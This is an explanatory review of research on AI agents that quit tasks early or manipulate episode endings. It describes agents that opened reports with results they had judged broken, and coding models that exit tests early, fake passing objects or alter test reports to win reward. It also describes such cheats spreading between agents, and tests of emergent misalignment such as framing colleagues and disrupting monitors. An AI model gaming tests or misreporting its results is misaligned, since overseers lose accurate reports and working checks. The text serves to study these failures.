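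In one run, an agent was asked to test whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model beat the network by 22.4%, but the network had hardly learned anything. In its own review, the agent called this comparison "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a better comparison by changing one line, but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

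The agent had written down the problem, so false belief doesn't explain this well. Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in these systems forces the agent to change its report after reviewing it, so the agent can write its criticism and move on. They suggest that the software could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they didn't test this.

The 82.5% figure is less certain than it looks, because judging whether an agent failed to act on its own criticism is harder than judging whether it invented a citation. Fei and colleagues are less confident about this whole group of failures. The figure also does not measure early stopping in the ordinary sense, which they count separately. Early stopping and two related patterns, settling for local improvements and sticking with a failed approach, appeared about 390 times in total, so early stopping can have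 affected at most about half of the runs, and probably far fewer. Every run also had a time and token limit, which may have discouraged some agents from making repairs.

### Short examples, short runs

Training can teach an agent to stop too soon. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) used supervised training, without rewards, to teach a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use websites by imitating recorded examples. Most examples contained a single interaction, such as setting a filter or editing a spreadsheet cell, and ended with a "done" step. Examples averaged about six steps.

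The trained model became much better at single interactions on new websites, where its success rate rose from 55% to 80%. On whole tasks, which often combine several interactions, it stopped much sooner than before:

| Test | Median steps, before training | Median steps, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sites in the study's own test | 18 | 9 | 38.7% | 39.2% |
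| WebArena-Lite | 40 | 8 | 27.1% | 20.3% |
| WebVoyager | 80 | 9 | 45.5% | 32.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 14 | 17.9% | 8.6% |

Before training, the median run was more than five times as long on one test as on another. Afterwards, the medians on all four tests were between 8 and 14 steps, much closer to the length of the training examples. The agent seems to have learned roughly how long a run should be, as well as how to carry out each interaction.

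Not all the lost steps were useful. On WebArena-Lite and Online-Mind2Web, the medians of 40 and 100 were also the limits on actions, so the untrained agent typically kept going until the software cut it off. On the new sites, the trained agent took half as many steps with no loss of success. (The trained agent had a lower limit on WebVoyager, 40 actions instead of 100, which may have slightly reduced its score there.)

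### Removing the "done" step

To test whether early stopping was the main problem, Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained the model on the same examples without the final "done" steps. On the new sites and WebArena-Lite, this agent ran to its 40-action limit in 96% of episodes. Its success rate was 34.4% on the new sites and 22.5% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 39.2% and 20.3% for the agent that had learned to stop. Neither difference was statistically significant.

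The agent scored lower on the new sites partly because it had no practice at submitting an answer, which agents also do in the "done" step. It scored 23.8% on the 21 tasks that required an answer, against 34.9% for the other agent, but the two were almost equal on the 41 tasks that needed no answer, at 39.8% and 41.5%.

This makes early stopping look more like a symptom than the main cause of failure. The agent had practised interactions one at a time and hadn't learned to combine them, so extra steps didn't help. Combining them is difficult even for agents without this training. Ten other agents in the study averaged 62% success on tasks with a single interaction. On longer tasks, their success rate fell roughly as though each interaction had an independent 62% chance of success, which gives about 24% for a task with three.

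Adding a planner did help. An untrained copy of the model divided each task into short instructions, and the trained model carried them out one by one. Success rose to 58.1% on the new sites and 36.4% on WebArena-Lite. When the planner directed an untrained model instead, success was 45.2% and 30.7%. The trained model had still learned only from short examples, but its jobs were now short too, and the planner decided when the whole task was over. This took more computation, averaging 36 model calls per task on the new sites, compared with 14 for the trained agent alone.

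In the experiment without "done" steps, the agent went from stopping too soon to almost never stopping, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would do if it stopped at the right moment. The experiment also included only 62 tasks on the new sites, so it could have missed a modest gain.

### A reward that made guessing pay

The reward used in reinforcement learning can also teach a model to stop too soon. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about long videos. The model sees a few frames and can request more from any part of the video before it answers. When the researchers rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers, the model quickly learned to answer without requesting more frames.

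Suppose a correct answer and correct formatting earn one point each, and a formatting mistake loses both. A correctly formatted guess among six options earns about 1.17 points on average. If requesting frames raises accuracy to 50%, but the model makes a formatting mistake in 30% of those attempts, it averages 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 points, so guessing is better. Without the formatting reward, a guess averages about 0.17 points and requesting frames averages 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so requesting frames is better.

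He and colleagues compared training with and without the formatting reward, and requests fell rapidly in the version with the reward. This is good evidence of strategic quitting, because the stopping behaviour changed with the reward. A penalty for overlong answers can create a similar incentive.

### Paying for extra turns

A designer might try to prevent early answers by rewarding the model for taking more turns. He et al. tested a survival bonus of 0.2 points for each turn before the answer, capped at 0.6. The average number of turns rose to more than three, then abruptly collapsed around training step 270. The model also stopped reasoning. It repeated its chosen action where the reasoning should have been, then gave a random answer.

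In a second version, the model received the bonus only if its answer was correct. Training collapsed even sooner, at around step 170. This rule stops the model from earning points by stalling and then answering wrongly, but a longer, less accurate method can still score higher. An immediate answer that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 points on average. A correct answer after three extra turns earns 1.6, so a method that uses those turns and is right only 40% of the time averages 0.64.

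This explains why the runs grew longer, but not why they became short again, since short runs give up the bonus. He and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable multi-turn training, which the bonus made worse. If they are right, the model returned to short runs because training broke down, not because it had found a better way to earn reward.

Rewarding particular actions also failed when the model received the bonus regardless of its answer. It repeatedly requested the same frame number or packed several requests into one turn. The most successful reward in the smaller experiments gave 0.2 points for looking up the frame at a particular time, if the answer was correct and the model's actions matched its reasoning. The model trained this way answered 56.1% of questions correctly on the Video-Holmes benchmark and used 10.2 frames on average. Each batch contains at least eight frames,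 so most of its runs must have been short. A good reward for investigation therefore doesn't have to produce long runs.

### Asking an agent to carry on

Developers can also make a trained model continue without retraining it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with a reasoning model in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (January 2025). When the model was about to end its reasoning, they suppressed the token that marks the end and added the word "Wait". Accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 50% to 57%, or about two more of the 30 questions. The gains levelled off as they repeated this, and suppressing the token too often could send the model into a loop.

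Kang and colleagues tested continuation over much longer runs. Whenever an agent stopped, the software sent a message asking it to keep working. If the record of the run grew too long, the model summarized it and restarted from the summary. The average score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 out of 16 for DeepSeek, and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. These averages compare separate sets of runs, and the summaries may explain part of the difference. But scores also rose after the first stop within individual runs, so some of those stops came too early. For DeepSeek, continuing added 2.44 points on tasks that a stronger model had fully solved and 1.20 on the rest.

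The gains soon shrank. DeepSeek's score rose by an average of 1.57 points between turns 101 and 200, but by only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Meanwhile, the share of turns in which the agent simply tried to stop again rose from 1% to 42%.

One attempt to stop is weak evidence that an agent has reached its limit, but several close together are much stronger evidence that it won't make progress without some other change. Kang and colleagues looked for points in a run where at least four of the last 20 responses were attempts to stop. From there until the next summary or the end of the run, the score didn't rise in 96.1% of cases for DeepSeek and 99.6% for MiMo.

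The scoring in this experiment also favoured continuing. An agent could submit work repeatedly and kept credit for its best result, so extra turns could never lower its score. In ordinary work, extra turns can make the result worse, for example when a coding agent that must keep editing breaks a program that already works.

Let $u$ be the share of stops at which the task is unfinished, $q$ the chance that continuing completes an unfinished task, and $d$ the chance that continuing spoils a finished one. Making the agent continue after every stop raises its success rate only if

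$$u\,q > (1-u)\,d.$$

Suppose $q$ is 10% and $d$ is 5%. If 70% of stops are premature, continuing gains seven successes per 100 tasks and loses 1.5. If only 20% are premature, it gains two and loses four. The extra turns also take time and compute, which makes continuing less attractive in both cases. A developer can improve this trade-off by checking the work first and sending the agent back only when something is missing.

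More turns also help little if the agent uses them badly. *NL2Repo-Bench* found that scores rose steadily as the turn limit increased from 50 to 200. But Kimi K2, which averaged 275 turns without a limit, passed 22.7% of the tests, barely more than GPT-5 did with an average of 78 turns. One of Fei and colleagues' agents was scored on its average across six problems. A score of −12.1 on one problem pulled the average down to −2.03. The agent recognised this, but after one failed attempt to improve that score, it put its remaining effort into a problem where it was already ahead. The average rose only to −1.96.

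### Agents that need many turns

Some training makes an agent more dependent on having enough turns. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared small models before and after reinforcement learning while varying the number of turns allowed. The prompt always told the model how many turns remained. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts. Both trained versions used GRPO, one always with the full turn limit and the other with varying limits.

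| Task | Share of turns allowed | Before training | Trained with full limit | Trained with varying limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| Programming | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Grid navigation | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| Grid navigation | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Tool use | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Tool use | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
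| Database queries | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

When allowed all its turns, the model trained at the full limit did better on every task than it had before training. When allowed only a quarter of them, it did no better on any task and slightly or moderately worse on three. The size of this effect depends on the algorithm and the task. At a quarter of the limit, two other algorithms, GiGPO and PPO, still improved grid navigation, but all three algorithms made programming worse.

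The likely reason is that training mainly improved the model's ability to recover from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained models in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model did better in only 47% of programming situations and 43% of grid situations, but in about two thirds of cases after the researchers inserted a mistake. Continuing from these mistakes, it solved 38.5% of the programming tasks, while the untrained model solved 22.9%. An agent that relies on correcting its mistakes needs enough turns to do so, and a tight limit can end the run first.

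For the last column of the table, Zhu and colleagues varied the limit during training from 10% to 100% of the full number of turns. A run that didn't finish in time received no reward. Varying the limit improved results at a quarter of the full limit on all four tasks, without reducing them at the full limit. Both trained models could see how many turns remained, so the model needed practice under short limits as well as that information. If a wrong answer also receives no reward, the zero reward for running out of time gives an agent no reason to give up.

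## When is an early exit a way to cheat the score?

A robot that falls over to avoid step penalties gives up on its task and gets a low score. Other agents end an episode, or keep it from ending, to get a higher score than their performance on the task merits. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed.

### Dying to replay a level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that trained agents were already known to find. The agent lets itself die at a precise moment on Level 1, then has to repeat part of that level, where it earns more points than it would on Level 2.

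Suppose replaying part of Level 1 earns 5,000 points, and a beginner would earn only 2,000 by spending the same life on Level 2. Dying to get the replay then gains 3,000 points. The designer wanted the agent to advance, but the score counts the replayed points as if they were new. An agent that had mastered Level 2 might earn 10,000 points there and have no reason to die, but an agent that keeps replaying Level 1 gets little practice at Level 2.

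Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent every death on Level 1. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked dangerous moves, and a neural network trained on those decisions then took over the blocking. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent without blocking. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The network presumably failed to detect the danger because that position looked different from its training examples.

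The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training labels and then retrained it, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. But the agent could still raise its score by finding a death that the network missed.

### Pausing so as not to lose

An agent can also exploit a score by keeping the game from ending. In 2013, Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games by trying to increase numbers in the game's memory that had tended to rise while a person played. In Tetris, each placed piece earned a few points, so the program stacked pieces quickly without completing a single line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

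The score did not penalize waiting, so a paused game looked better than a lost one. It may even have looked like slow progress, since some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, can keep rising during a pause. In another game, Bubble Bobble, the same program paused for about 1,000 frames when it was in danger. It used the time to search for a better sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters.

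Murphy's program was a search method, not a trained policy. It tried sequences of button presses in a simulated console and chose the one with the best result. A large enough penalty for each paused frame would therefore have changed its next decision, whereas a trained policy would have needed more training before its behaviour changed.

### Tests that never finish

Developers often train coding agents with automatic tests. The test program runs the agent's code, compares its results with the right answers and reports whether any check failed. Some models learn to write code that makes the test program exit and report success before it can record a failure. The training software then counts the unfinished test as passed.

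OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the company had detected models subverting tests in coding tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a research task on which OpenAI's o3 model eventually cheated in every run. Cheating of all kinds was more than 43 times as common in the set of tasks that included this one as in another set, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program. METR adds that the tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model was different.

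Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied this kind of cheating in a controlled setting. They trained four small open models with GRPO on programming problems, using a test program that three shortcuts could fool:

- The code ends the test early with a report of success.
- The code returns an object that counts as equal to any answer.
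- The code adds a settings file that makes failed tests appear as passes.

A second, stricter test program checked the results but did not affect the reward. It ran the code separately and compared the returned value with the correct answer, so code that quit early returned nothing and failed.

In one set of runs, where the prompt described the shortcuts, all four models learned to pass the ordinary test but almost never passed the strict one. Forbidding the shortcuts delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. In another set, the models had only read about the shortcuts in earlier training documents, and Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B came to rely mainly on the early exit.

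### What else do models learn from the shortcut?

A model rewarded for cheating on tests might learn to behave badly elsewhere too. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). It taught models about shortcuts through a prompt or artificial documents, then trained them on coding tasks where the shortcuts worked. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that discovered the shortcuts went on to misbehave in unrelated tests.

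Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the same three kinds of shortcut that Hu and colleagues used. After some training in following instructions, the models practised programming problems on which the shortcuts worked. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved:

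| Model and run | Average over six tests | "Frame Colleague" test | "Monitor Disruption" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misbehaviour in the first run comes from one test, Frame Colleague, without which the average would be 2.4%. Golechha and colleagues therefore describe the wider misbehaviour as inconsistent, although the models learned to cheat reliably in most settings.

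The documents themselves may also have contributed. Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model misbehaved more after reading them, before any training on the coding tasks, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. But Olmo 32B also misbehaved significantly more than a version that had the same training with the shortcuts disabled, so rewarding the shortcuts seems to have had a separate effect. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker because its comparison version also became slightly worse. None of these results separates the effect of the early exit from that of the other two shortcuts.

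### Telling the model that the shortcut is acceptable

Developers can try to limit this spread through *inoculation prompting*, which means writing training prompts that request or allow the shortcut. The model is then following instructions when it cheats, which should make it less likely to learn cheating as a general habit. Developers remove the instruction before deploying the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on solutions that passed the test shown in the prompt but failed the hidden ones, and added instructions to care only about passing the visible test. With two of the four instructions, the trained model did better than the original, even though every training example was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well.

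*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the idea on number puzzles with a checking program that the model could alter. The training prompt described this loophole, and two Qwen models used it almost every time. When the researchers removed the description, the cheating almost disappeared. The models had learned to cheat only in response to that description, so a similar sentence in a user's prompt might bring the cheating back.

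The effect on wider misbehaviour is less certain. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, including ones that requested, allowed or forbade cheating. The model learned to cheat with all six, fastest when the prompt requested it. Differences in wider misbehaviour were less clear than in Anthropic's study, and each version had only one training run. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also says that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

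### How the shortcut spreads between agents

Coding agents often build on one another's work, so a shortcut that one agent learns can reach others. Hu and colleagues showed agents up to ten programs by a model that had learned to cheat. The programs solved other tasks and had all passed the ordinary test. The table shows how often agents that saw ten programs cheated on their first attempt at a new task:

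| Agent | Examples mainly with early exits | Examples mainly with altered test reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.7% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.1% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0.4% |

The early exit spread less readily than the settings-file trick. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because a settings file looks like a normal part of a project, while a command to quit has no obvious connection with the problem.

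An agent that rarely cheats on its first attempt may still cheat on later ones. After seeing ten programs with altered reports, GPT-5.5 used a shortcut on 24.9% of the tasks that it had failed on its first attempt and could retry. These tasks were probably harder than average, and the agent had several more chances to cheat, so this rate is not directly comparable with the first-attempt rate.

The researchers also let agents pass programs along a chain, each learning from the one before. Suppose each agent sees $k$ passing programs. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them does, and $u_0$ the chance that it solves the task when none of them does. While cheating is rare, each link in the chain multiplies the share of passing programs that cheat by

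$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

With five programs, a 4% chance of copying the cheat and an 80% chance of solving the task, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.25, so cheating dies out. If the tasks are so hard that agents solve only 10% of them, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and cheating doubles at each link, because fewer honest programs pass and the cheats make up a larger share of what the next agent sees.

Across all tasks in the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. But on hard tasks, early exits became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, even though only the first agent saw the original model's code. The code comments justifying the exit also became more persuasive.

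Hu and colleagues trained the original models to cheat, so the results show that shortcuts can spread but don't measure how often they do so in ordinary projects. A separate agent that reviewed each program blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. It let more cheats through when it could see that the program had passed the ordinary test.

### Is "strategic" the right word?

An early exit is strategic in the sense used so far if the agent learned it because exiting scores higher than continuing. The Road Runner agent and the models that Hu and colleagues trained both meet this definition. In everyday use, though, "strategic" suggests that the agent knows how its score works and chooses to exit for that reason.

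An agent can maximise reward without this knowledge. The Road Runner agent chose its moves from small grey images of the screen, and Saunders and colleagues describe its discovery of the second exploit as a random search. Similarly, if one attempt during GRPO training happens to quit early and passes, training makes that attempt more likely, whether or not the model represents the test program.

Language models can sometimes identify a shortcut as unintended. After training, one of Hu and colleagues' models could still identify the shortcuts as reward hacks when asked, yet it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking. Models also cheated when prompted not to. But a model can have this information without using it to choose an action.

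The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B nearly always left the shortcut out of their reasoning or presented it as legitimate. They may have been concealing it, or the shortcut may be a habit that runs separately from the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues saw models try to solve a problem properly in their reasoning and then submit a cheat anyway, and suggest memorisation as a possible cause.

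A model may quit a test early out of learned habit or because it expects quitting to earn a pass. Suppose a developer changes the scoring so that unfinished tests count as failures, but doesn't retrain the model. If the model can read the new test program, one acting from habit should still quit, while one that quits in order to pass should stop. It might then solve the problem honestly or look for another flaw. If the model doesn't know about the change, it may keep quitting in either case.

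With retraining, the early exit should fade in both cases because it no longer earns a reward. A model that understands the test program could find another flaw by inspecting it, while one that doesn't would have to find one by chance. A new exploit alone is weak evidence of understanding, since the Road Runner agent also found one. It is stronger evidence if the model finds the exploit within a few attempts and only after reading the test program.

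GPT-5.5's behaviour after failed attempts is consistent with using the shortcut to pass, but it could also have been copying the examples it had seen. In *Countdown-Code*, the models might have understood the loophole or just learned to respond to a fixed sentence. A more informative test would be to describe a different loophole to those trained models and check whether they use it. A model that had learned only to respond to the original sentence would be unlikely to use the new loophole.
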